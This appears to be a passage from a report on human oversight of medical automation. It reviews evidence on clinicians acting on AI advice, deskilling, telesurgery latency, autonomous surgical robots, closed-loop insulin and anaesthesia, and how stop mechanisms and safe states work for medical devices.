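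The estimates are more useful for checking optimistic assumptions. Correcting half of the AI's errors while spoiling only 1% of its correct outputs, as in the earlier invented example, would be far better than any result in the table. Most studies don't allow this check because they report only overall accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They want future studies to report separately on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, especially those where the AI is wrong.

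### When the AI checks the clinician

In all of these experiments, the clinician decides after seeing the AI's answer. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, the clinician decides first and the AI then checks her work. The clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A program called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, checks their notes for mistakes in the background. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she can still keep her original decision.

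The advantage of this arrangement is that the clinician forms her own opinion first, so she cannot simply copy the AI's. A wrong alert does no harm unless she acts on it, but the AI can help only if she takes its correct alerts seriously.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support program. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. They found that clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

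At first, clinicians with the program ignored most of its warnings. In the first month, they left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected clinicians to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. This suggests that a clinic's management may affect how often clinicians wrongly reject the software's advice as much as the software itself does.

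Better records may not make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics, in which 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

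AI Consult may therefore have prevented a few treatment failures or none. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest improvement. But clinicians with the program again wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those responses were to alerts the panel had rated safe and appropriate, since it rated only 82 alerts lower.

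Clinicians at Penda thus failed far more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason for its weaker result. Some clinicians may also have ignored advice for reasons the panel couldn't see, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

### Loss of skill

The experiments so far measure what clinicians do while using AI. To detect deskilling, researchers have to observe how clinicians work without it.

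The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as she works. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it.

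*Augmentation or erosion* also reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that had introduced such AI. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the AI caused this drop, doctors who had become used to it were missing adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100 when they worked without it.

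The study was an observational before-and-after comparison. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but a heavier workload, a different mix of patients or another change over those months could still explain the fall. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention on days without the AI, a lapse that might be easy to reverse.

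Other evidence suggests that clinicians can learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. That study was also observational and had only six endoscopists. At Penda, the share of visits in which the clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A program that tells clinicians what they overlooked would plausibly teach them more than one that does the looking for them, but nobody has tested this properly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce,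 and notes that recent studies in routine practice have questioned whether the AI improves detection at all.

### Facts that somebody has to gather

A vignette gives the AI and the clinician the same information. In practice, someone has to get that information from a patient who may be frightened or confused, or may not mention the most important symptom. Goh and colleagues' cases came from real patients, but physicians had already selected and summarised the findings, so GPT-4's score of 92% depended partly on doctors' work. Goh and colleagues warn against using this score to justify letting GPT-4 diagnose patients without oversight.

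In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public a medical scenario and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full text of the scenarios identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked to the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the models' suggestions.

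A clinician would know better than a layperson which details matter, but the study shows that a model's score on a complete case description poorly predicts how well it will do when a person has to describe the case. An AI that questioned patients directly would face the same problem.

Clinicians working from a vignette also can't learn facts that the software lacks, for instance by asking the patient's daughter what happened. This probably makes them look worse at correcting the AI than they would be at the bedside. But physicians in an experiment work without interruptions and know that someone will grade them, which may make them look better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of these models have used fixed text. Physicians in that study instead received AI suggestions by voice while they were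 still questioning a simulated patient, though no real patient's health was at stake.

The AI-only arm is the least realistic of the three. Nobody treated patients based on GPT-4's answers in Goh and colleagues' trial, or on CORA's in the skin disease study. Even in MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist read every scan. So researchers know how often AI alone agrees with an answer key, but they know much less about what happens to patients when nobody can catch its mistakes.

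A hospital can partly fill this gap without putting patients at risk. At Penda, AI Consult also ran in a "shadow mode" for clinicians in the control group, recording the alerts it would have raised without showing them to anyone. A hospital could record an AI's decisions this way, wait until the patients' true diagnoses are known, and count how many errors the AI would have made alone. It could then compare that number with how many errors its clinicians make when they see the AI's output.

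## Surgery, telesurgery and closed-loop treatment: can a person intervene in time?

To intervene, a person needs situational awareness, time and a means of acting, and in physical treatment time is often the scarcest of the three. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can usually spend another minute on it before overruling the AI, but a surgeon watching a moving instrument has to decide while it keeps moving.

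The time an intervention takes is easiest to measure in telesurgery, where a surgeon at a console in one hospital controls a robot operating on a patient in another. Telesurgery doesn't test AI, because the surgeon makes every movement herself, but someone supervising an autonomous robot from a distance would face the same delays and would also have to work out what the robot was doing.

### From camera to surgeon to instrument

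The signal makes a round trip:

1. An endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, films the inside of the patient's body, and an encoder compresses the video.
2. The network carries the video to the surgeon's hospital, where a decoder unpacks it for her display.
3. The surgeon sees the image and moves her hands.
4. Sensors in the console measure her hand movements and send them back over the network as commands.
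5. The robot moves the instruments.

Latency is the delay between an event at the patient and the arrival of the remote operator's response. Published figures usually cover only part of it. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) gives 20 milliseconds (ms) for a typical network connection within one country and another 50 ms for encoding and decoding video. The robot's mechanical delay, usually under 100 ms, and the surgeon's reaction time add to that total.

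Surgeons first operated across the Atlantic in September 2001, when a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The operation took 54 minutes, according to the review *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery*. The table shows reported latencies for this and later operations on people. *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026) is the source for most of them.

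| Year | Route | Distance | Reported latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | New York to Strasbourg | 6,200 km | 155 ms |
| 2003 | Hamilton to North Bay, Canada | 400 km | 135–140 ms |
| 2022 | Between Xinjiang and Jiangsu, China | 5,000 km | over 310 ms |
| 2024 | Between Beijing and Rome | 8,000 km | 135 ms |
| 2025 | Florida to Angola | 11,000 km | 146 ms |
| 2026 | Guyana to Indore, India | 20,000 km | 290–300 ms |

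The Canadian figure comes from the spinal surgery review, but Yadav and colleagues say nobody formally quantified it. If the figure is right, distance explains very little of it, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second and covers 400 km each way in 4 ms. The rest came from the equipment and the network. The type of connection still matters today. At 5,000 km, Yadav and colleagues give an average delay of 73 ms over a dedicated line and 159 ms over 5G and ordinary local networks.

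Over very long distances, the signal's travel time sets a minimum latency that better equipment can't reduce. The straight-line distance from Guyana to Indore is about 14,000 km, so the reported 20,000 km is presumably the length of the cable route. A signal takes 200 ms to travel that far and back through fibre, which is about two-thirds of the latency in that operation.

### The delay at which surgeons get worse

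Nankaku and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons. The participants used a surgical robot to put forceps into numbered holes, lift a rope, move sticks and transfer rings between rods. Earlier laboratory studies had used still targets. Organs move as the patient breathes, so the researchers put the equipment for the tasks on a platform that moved 1 cm from side to side, 12 times a minute. The table shows how long two of the tasks took.

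| Total delay | Forceps into holes (one hand) | Moving rings (two hands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 18.8 s | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 23.3 s | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 23.9 s | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 27.9 s | 58.7 s |

Even a 70 ms delay slowed people down, and at 150 ms the ring task took 44% longer than with no delay. The difference between 70 and 100 ms was not statistically significant. Mistakes such as dropping a ring rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms. Experienced robotic surgeons with a 100 ms delay were about as fast as beginners with none. Nankaku and colleagues conclude that a delay of up to 100 ms may be acceptable.

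That limit is approximate, because only five of the participants were experienced robotic surgeons and the delays were always tested in increasing order. Practice may have hidden some of the effect of delay, or fatigue may have exaggerated it.

Other studies have found much higher limits. Nankaku and colleagues cite limits from 200 to 500 ms, and the review *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes an experiment that put the maximum at about 600 ms. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* finds no consensus on the limit and suggests a reason for the spread. With a short delay, the surgeon still moves straight to the target, but with a longer one she repeatedly overshoots and corrects. She can still finish the task, but more slowly, so the limit depends on whether a study measures whether she can finish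 or whether she performs as well as usual.

Surgeons can also compensate by slowing down, which may explain why the operation from Guyana, which lasted four hours and fifty minutes, ended without adverse events despite latency three times Nankaku and colleagues' limit. Slowing down works as long as the patient's condition allows it, but a torn artery keeps bleeding while the surgeon works slowly. A single successful operation can't show how the surgeon would have coped with such an emergency. Asif, Javaid and colleagues ask in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* (2026) whether current clinical claims about latency are too optimistic.

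### Remote against local surgery

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) reports the first randomised trial comparing telesurgery with local robotic surgery. The trial enrolled 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed their prostate or part of a kidney removed. The surgeons, who had each done more than 500 robotic operations, operated either from the patient's hospital or from 1,000 to 2,800 km away.

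An operation counted as successful if it went as planned, with no obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs and no switch to another method. Surgeons successfully completed all 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure happened before the patient was anaesthetised, when equipment crushed a cable. He had his operation three days later. Remote operations took a median of 152 minutes and local ones 135, a difference that could be due to chance. One patient in the remote group had a heart attack, which the researchers did not consider directly related to the surgery.

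Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to call telesurgery non-inferior if its success rate was at most 10 percentage points lower, which is a generous margin for surgery. Telesurgery passed this test easily, but with no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could still be about 9%. The surgical teams also judged their own success, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the robot.

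Average network latency was 20 to 48 ms, depending on the route. If the video equipment added 50 ms, as in Nankaku and colleagues' system, the total would have been roughly 70 to 100 ms. The trial therefore supports telesurgery at delays most people already considered acceptable, but provides little evidence about delays of 300 ms.

It also provides little evidence about emergencies. Each patient's operating room had a second console so that a local surgeon could take over if the remote system failed, but nobody had to use it. The successful remote operations show that the surgeons could control the robot from afar when things went well, but not that they could stop it in time if something went wrong.

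### How far an instrument travels before it stops

The distance an instrument travels after something goes wrong is

*d* = *v*(*L* + *r*)

where *v* is its speed, *L* is the round-trip latency without the surgeon's reaction, and *r* is her reaction time. Suppose that the instrument moves at 20 mm per second and she reacts in 250 ms. With a round-trip latency of 500 ms, it travels 20 × 0.75 = 15 mm before her stop command takes effect. With 150 ms, it travels 8 mm.

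The table also includes a faster speed, 50 mm per second, which was the limit on a robot used to operate on rabbits in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon's hand-held instruments in that study moved at up to 110 mm per second.

| Round-trip latency | Distance at 20 mm/s | Distance at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5 mm | 12.5 mm |
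| 50 ms | 6 mm | 15 mm |
| 150 ms | 8 mm | 20 mm |
| 300 ms | 11 mm | 27.5 mm |
| 500 ms | 15 mm | 37.5 mm |

The first row matters most because it shows that even with no latency, the instrument moves 5 mm at the slower speed before the surgeon reacts, enough to go through the wall of an artery. Having the surgeon beside the patient reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

The calculation is also optimistic. A reaction time of 250 ms is realistic for someone who is waiting for a simple signal and already knows what to do. A surgeon who has to recognise that the robot has mistaken one duct for another may need several seconds. Yee and colleagues also measured a pure delay of 85 ms in their robot's arm, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 ms. An arm like this, moving at 20 mm per second, would travel roughly another 6 mm if it received the stop as an ordinary movement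 command. A separate brake might act faster.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed at which a person could still stop the instrument within a chosen distance. The instrument could move at no more than 2.5 mm per second to stop within 1 mm at a latency of 150 ms. A robot could work at that speed near a large blood vessel, but probably not for a whole operation.

The alternative is to put the protective functions in the robot at the patient's side. If the instrument is moving at 20 mm per second, a controller that checks its position 1,000 times a second can detect that it has crossed a boundary within 0.02 mm, although the arm still needs time to stop. The controller can also limit force and speed, and none of these functions depends on the network or on anyone's reactions.

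However, a local limit protects only against dangers that its designers or the surgeon anticipated. If someone draws the boundary on the wrong side of a vessel, the robot will stay inside the boundary even as it cuts the vessel. A person is still better placed to notice that the plan is wrong, and can often do so before the instrument moves.

### When the link fails

A surgeon's stop command normally travels over the same link as her other commands, so if the link fails, so does her stop button. The robot therefore has to detect the loss itself and stop following old commands. Nankaku and colleagues' console sent 1,000 commands a second, so a 100 ms gap would mean 100 missing commands. A robot that kept moving at 20 mm per second through that gap would travel 2 mm. Stopping the robot after fewer missing commands would reduce this distance but also halt the operation more often for harmless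 interruptions.

After that, somebody in the operating room has to take over. The Chinese trial used dedicated lines with a backup, as well as the second console. Yadav and colleagues describe a study on pigs in which surgeons in Florida and Shanghai passed control of one robot back and forth several times per operation, including during critical steps. This shows that surgeons can transfer control smoothly when both are ready. A local surgeon who suddenly has to take over partway through an operation has less situational awareness, and she needs to have been following it on a screen.

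The link can also fail partially. During a gallbladder operation on a live pig, described in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), the console stopped receiving updates on the state of the patient-side robot for 3.7 minutes, more than a tenth of the robotic part of the operation. The team had to restart the software. They excluded the interruption from their analysis of the surgeon's movements, which makes sense for studying how well a console works, but a hospital deciding whether to use one would want to know what the surgeon could see and do during those minutes.

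### Gallbladders without a surgeon's hands

If a surgeon can't react fast enough, the robot might do the operation itself. The best-known attempt so far is SRT-H, a system developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University. In a test on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, it completed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on all eight without a surgeon controlling it (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, 2025).

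SRT-H consists of two AI models and runs on a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally control by hand. Every three seconds, a planning model uses recent camera images to produce an instruction in ordinary language, such as to grab the gallbladder or move the right arm further right. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, Kim and colleagues trained both models on about 17 hours of recordings in which people operated on tissue from 34 pigs. The recordings included people correcting their own mistakes.

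The phase has 17 steps, and SRT-H completed every one on every gallbladder. It paused for people to load clips and change tools, which a nurse would do in a normal operation. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. For that comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they didn't clip or cut, which allowed the surgeon to work on the same tissue.

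Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The tissue was also easier to operate on than a patient's, since it didn't bleed or move with breathing.

ZME Science reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure. This is an advantage over a robot that can't recover from a slip, but it makes supervision harder. A surgeon who stepped in at every error would interrupt corrections that were about to work. She might learn to wait, and then wait too long on the one occasion when the robot didn't recover. Experience could make this form of automation bias worse, since each successful correction would give her more reason to wait.

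### Live animals

In 2022, an older robot from the same university, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), stitched intestines in four live pigs through small incisions. However, Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan.

Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a system that removes a live rabbit's appendix. They attached sensors to ordinary surgical instruments, recorded 849 attempts by a surgeon on four rabbits, and trained a model to reproduce the movements with two robot arms. They then tested the system once on each of four other rabbits, using an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current.

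The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the system the phase of the operation. She could take control back at any moment. The system completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each, without her touching the instruments. In the fourth, an automatic safety function stopped one arm at the handover because a joint was near its limit. The surgeon finished that operation by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation.

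The work in this experiment was divided according to how much time each task allowed. The surgeon chose the phase, which takes seconds and requires an understanding of the operation. The software's own estimate of the phase matched hers only 24.6% of the time. The fast protections were automatic. For example, the robot would abort if an instrument's shaft moved more than 5 mm from the point where it was supposed to enter the body. This distance never exceeded 0.84 mm under the model's control, and it exceeded 5 mm that day only when a person was controlling the robot.

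That last result suggests that the automatic limit should stay on during manual control as well. It doesn't show that the person was a worse surgeon, since people may have controlled the arms during more awkward movements, such as positioning them. The electrosurgical instrument had safeguards too, and fired only if the model requested it twice in a row, the jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it.

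Robots still have difficulty cutting soft tissue, even outside the body. *ProCut* (2026) describes a robot that dissects chicken skin along a path a person has drawn on the camera image. The person also grasps the skin by remote control and pulls it tight. After each cut, the software estimates where the tissue has parted and adjusts the next cut. The robot succeeded in half of its trials on real tissue, with cuts about 5 cm long.

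None of these systems has operated on a patient. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, a figure Yee and colleagues take from its manufacturer. So hospitals have used surgical robots almost entirely with surgeons in control, and we can't infer from that experience how safe an autonomous robot would be without a surgeon.

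### Is the eye an exception?

The trade association COCIR's example of a robot that operates on the eye combines three difficulties that have different solutions.

A surgeon's hand trembles by about a tenth of a millimetre, which matters a great deal when she is peeling a membrane from the retina. A robot can filter out this tremor while she continues to steer. Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *First-in-human study of the safety and viability of intraocular robotic surgery*, randomly assigned 12 patients in Oxford to have such a membrane removed with a robot's help or by hand. The surgeon directed the robot with a hand controller that scaled down her movements. The two methods were equally successful, though operating with the robot took longer. The trial was very small, but it shows that a robot can steady a surgeon's movements without taking control from her.

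When the instrument moves 1 mm for every 10 mm the surgeon moves her hand, she can place it more accurately than she could unaided. She still needs to see where the instrument is and how hard it is pressing, because forces on the retina are often too small to feel.

Tissue motion is harder to correct than the surgeon's tremor, and filtering the tremor does not reduce it. The eye shifts with the patient's pulse and breathing, and a patient under local anaesthetic may suddenly move his head. If the platform in Nankaku and colleagues' experiment moved smoothly and 1 cm to each side, its top speed was about 13 mm per second, so the target could move 1.3 mm during a 100 ms delay. An eye normally moves much less during surgery, but the margin for error is much smaller. Only a machine that measures the movement and responds within milliseconds could keep the instrument at a constant distance from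 the retina.

Eye surgery therefore gives a good reason to automate the response to sudden movement, but not the decisions about what to peel, where to begin and when to give up, which the surgeon has time to make.

### Insulin without carbohydrate counting

Treating diabetes is slow compared with surgery. A closed-loop device measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment to keep that variable in range. For people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. In a hybrid system, the user still has to count and enter the carbohydrates in each meal, because insulin injected under the skin takes longer to work than food takes to raise glucose.

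The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a device that doesn't require users to count carbohydrate, a tedious task that people often get wrong. Users enter their body weight at the start. At each meal, they enter only whether it is breakfast, lunch or dinner, and whether it has more carbohydrate than usual, less, or the usual amount. They can't adjust the insulin doses themselves.

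The trial lasted 13 weeks and had 326 participants aged 6 to 79, of whom 219 used the bionic pancreas. The others continued taking insulin in their usual way and used a continuous glucose sensor. Average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of glucose over the previous months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was about 11 percentage points higher with the device, or more than two and a half extra hours a day.

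Severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 times without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a real increase is also possible. Nobody in the trial had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The most common adverse event with the device was high glucose after a problem with the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body.

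These figures suggest that most users don't need to set their own doses. They also show that users still have to replace blocked tubes, because software can raise an alarm about high glucose but can't fix a blockage by ordering more insulin. Users usually have enough time to replace the tube if they notice the alarm.

### Removing the meal announcement too

A fully closed-loop system needs no information about meals and responds only after glucose rises. Two crossover trials from the University of Cambridge, each with 26 adults, compared eight weeks on such a system with eight weeks on other treatment.

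| Trial | Compared with | Time in range, fully closed loop | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (Daly and colleagues, 2023) | Usual insulin treatment | 66% | 32% |
| Type 1 diabetes (Boughton and colleagues, 2023) | Insulin pump with a glucose sensor | 50% | 36% |

Neither trial recorded any severe hypoglycaemia, but both were too small and short to measure the risk of rare events reliably. The participants with type 1 diabetes had struggled to control their glucose, and their trial shows that full automation was better for them than a pump they had to manage themselves. The trial did not compare full automation with a hybrid system that uses meal announcements.

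Automated insulin delivery without meal announcements may well be worse for many people with type 1 diabetes. A time in range of 50% is well short of the usual target of more than 70%. The main reason is probably delay, since glucose is already rising by the time the sensor detects a meal, and rapid-acting insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. Announcing a meal gives the software this information before a sensor can detect it. The late response is less of a problem for many people with type 2 diabetes because they still make some insulin of their own.

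If the software controlling an insulin pump has given too much insulin, the user can suspend the pump, but the insulin already under her skin will keep lowering her glucose for hours. The useful intervention is to eat sugar, which counteracts the insulin much faster, so a user who only knows how to stop the pump may not be safe.

It seems reasonable to remove the user's inputs one at a time and keep meal announcements optional, since people who reliably make them may benefit and those who usually forget lose little if the device stops prompting for them.

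### Anaesthesia

An anaesthetist works faster than a person with diabetes but slower than a robot's controller. *Closed-Loop Coadministration of Propofol and Remifentanil Guided by Bispectral Index* (Liu et al., 2011) compared automatic and manual control of two anaesthetic drugs during surgery, propofol to keep the patient unconscious and remifentanil to relieve pain. A monitor calculated the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 based on the brain's electrical activity, and the aim was to keep it between 40 and 60.

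The index was in range 82% of the time with automatic control, compared with 71% when anaesthetists adjusted the drugs themselves. A computer can keep making small changes throughout a long operation, while an anaesthetist may get bored and also has to watch the patient's breathing, blood pressure and blood loss.

The index only estimates how deeply unconscious the patient is. Muscle activity or electrical equipment can distort it, and the software would then adjust the drugs in response to a false reading. The anaesthetist can compare the index with the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and she also knows when the surgeon is about to make an incision. The trial tested automatic dosing with an anaesthetist present, so its result supports automating the small adjustments but not leaving the patient without an anaesthetist.

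### Tasks that leave enough time

Once an instrument has slipped next to a retina or an artery, a person can't usefully intervene, whether beside the patient or on another continent, because the movement is over within a fraction of a second. A person is also too slow to help in the first moments after a connection is lost. Only automatic limits at the patient's side act fast enough to protect the patient, and the surgeon's role is to choose suitable limits before the operation.

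A clinician has time to approve a plan, choose the next phase of an operation, change the target for an anaesthetic, or take over after the robot has stopped safely. Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiment suggests that involving the clinician in these decisions can make up for a serious weakness in the software. Diabetes treatment allows even more time, although announcing a meal beforehand helps more than correcting the dose afterwards.

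Having time to intervene helps only if the person notices the problem and knows what has already been done. A person with diabetes may have an hour to respond to a blocked tube, but she will miss that chance if she sleeps through the alarm. A local surgeon taking over from a remote colleague may have several minutes to do so, but needs to know which vessels he has already clipped.

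## How stop buttons and interrupt mechanisms work

Patients still need treatment after a stop button halts a machine. If a surgical robot stops while it is clamping a torn artery, someone has to repair the artery. If a ventilator stops, the patient still needs oxygen. Designers of stop mechanisms therefore have to decide what the device will do after it stops, and work out how long the patient can wait for a person to take over.

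Suppose that a pump is giving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient in shock. The body clears about half of the drug every two minutes. The pump stops, and a nurse needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to work out what has happened and two to connect another pump. By then less than a fifth of the drug is left in the patient's blood, and his blood pressure may already have collapsed. In general, a stop is safe only if

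*n* + *u* + *a* < *h*

where *n*, *u* and *a* are the times a person needs to notice the stop, understand it and act on it, and *h* is how long the patient can tolerate the state in which the device has left him. Good alarms and displays shorten the left side. A well-chosen safe state lengthens the right side.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, describes them in plain terms:

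- Category 0. Power to the motors goes off at once. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1. The motors bring the machine to a halt in a controlled way, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2. The motors bring the machine to a halt in a controlled way, and the power stays on.

*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, says that category 2 is for changing the operating mode and that nobody may rely on it in an emergency. This makes sense in a factory, where a motor that still has power could start again and crush someone. Factory engineers can usually assume that a machine without power is safe. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that they also treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protections.

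Losing power to a surgical robot during an operation can endanger the patient. These robots have a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which the International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2019), wrote to cover their "basic safety and essential performance". Essential performance means the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk, presumably including an arm's ability to keep hold of an artery it is clamping. According to the standard's introduction, as reproduced in VDE's *DIN EN IEC 80601-2-77* (2022), "the scientific foundation of safe use is still being expanded", and the IEC (2026) has drafted a new version.

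### A robot arm holding a bleeding vessel

Suppose a robot is clamping a torn artery in the abdomen when a fault occurs. The patient is on a ventilator, and the artery moves 1 cm with each breath. The robot could respond in four ways.

| Response | Effect on the patient | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Release: the jaws open | Bleeding starts again at once | No power, if a spring opens the jaws |
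| Rigid hold: the jaws stay shut and brakes lock the arm | The artery stays closed, but each breath pulls on it | Brakes and jaws that lock without power |
| Compliant hold: the jaws stay shut and the arm gives way when pulled | The artery stays closed with much less pull | Power and a working controller, or springs in the arm |
| Withdrawal: the arm leaves the body | The artery tears, or bleeds if the jaws open first | Power and a clear path out |

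A category 0 stop leads to either a release or a rigid hold, depending on how the manufacturer built the jaws and brakes. A category 1 stop ends in the same state, but the arm slows down smoothly first. A category 2 stop makes a compliant hold possible because the motors still have power. Withdrawal requires the arm to move again, so it isn't really a stop.

Releasing the artery is usually the worst choice. If it bleeds at 200 ml a minute and the surgeon needs 90 seconds to reach it, the patient loses 300 ml.

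A rigid hold prevents this, but the artery keeps moving while the clamp doesn't. The tissue and the arm behave roughly like two springs joined end to end, so the pull on the artery is

*F* = *x* × *k*<sub>t</sub>*k*<sub>a</sub> / (*k*<sub>t</sub> + *k*<sub>a</sub>)

where *x* is how far the tissue moves and *k*<sub>t</sub> and *k*<sub>a</sub> are the stiffness of the tissue and the arm. If the tissue has a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre and the arm doesn't give way at all, a 10 mm movement produces a pull of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300 g object. If the arm's stiffness is only 0.05 newtons per millimetre, the pull falls to about 0.43 newtons. These stiffnesses are invented, but they show why an arm that yields is gentler than one that locks.

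A compliant hold therefore looks best if the robot's controller is still working. If the controller caused the fault, letting it control a powered arm inside the patient could be the most dangerous of the four options. The manufacturer can avoid this by building springs into the arm or by adding a second, simpler controller for holding still. Without either of these, a rigid hold is probably safer. The anaesthetist can also pause the ventilator for a few seconds, which stops most of the movement while the surgeon puts on another clamp.

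Sometimes the robot should release its grip or withdraw its arms. If it has clamped the wrong artery and cut off the blood supply to the liver, it should let go. If the patient's heart stops and staff have to reach the chest, the arms must come out quickly.

The robot's functions also need different stops. When someone presses the button while an electrosurgical instrument is burning tissue, the current needs a category 0 stop, which cuts it at once, but the arm holding the artery may need a category 2 stop. A sensible sequence would be to cut the current, freeze the arms, keep the jaws shut, let the holding arm give way a little and sound the alarm. The jaws would open only after the surgeon confirms that she has secured the artery.

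Chemical engineers face a similar problem. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, explains that cutting the power to a refinery can cause the hazardous release that operators want to prevent, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Engineers therefore design the order of a shutdown in advance, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown.

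### Safe states and fallback modes

Some devices are safe when switched off. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve in the ear. If the voltage or current exceeds its limit, the device cuts the stimulation power immediately without involving its microcontroller, so a software fault can't prevent the stop. Stopping is safe because the patient loses only a treatment that can wait.

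Most closed-loop devices can't simply switch off. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on these devices, which include automatic ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning. It refers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these controllers, which defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

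The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump can alert the staff and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. Engineers call this open-loop operation, because the pump no longer adjusts the dose to the patient's response.

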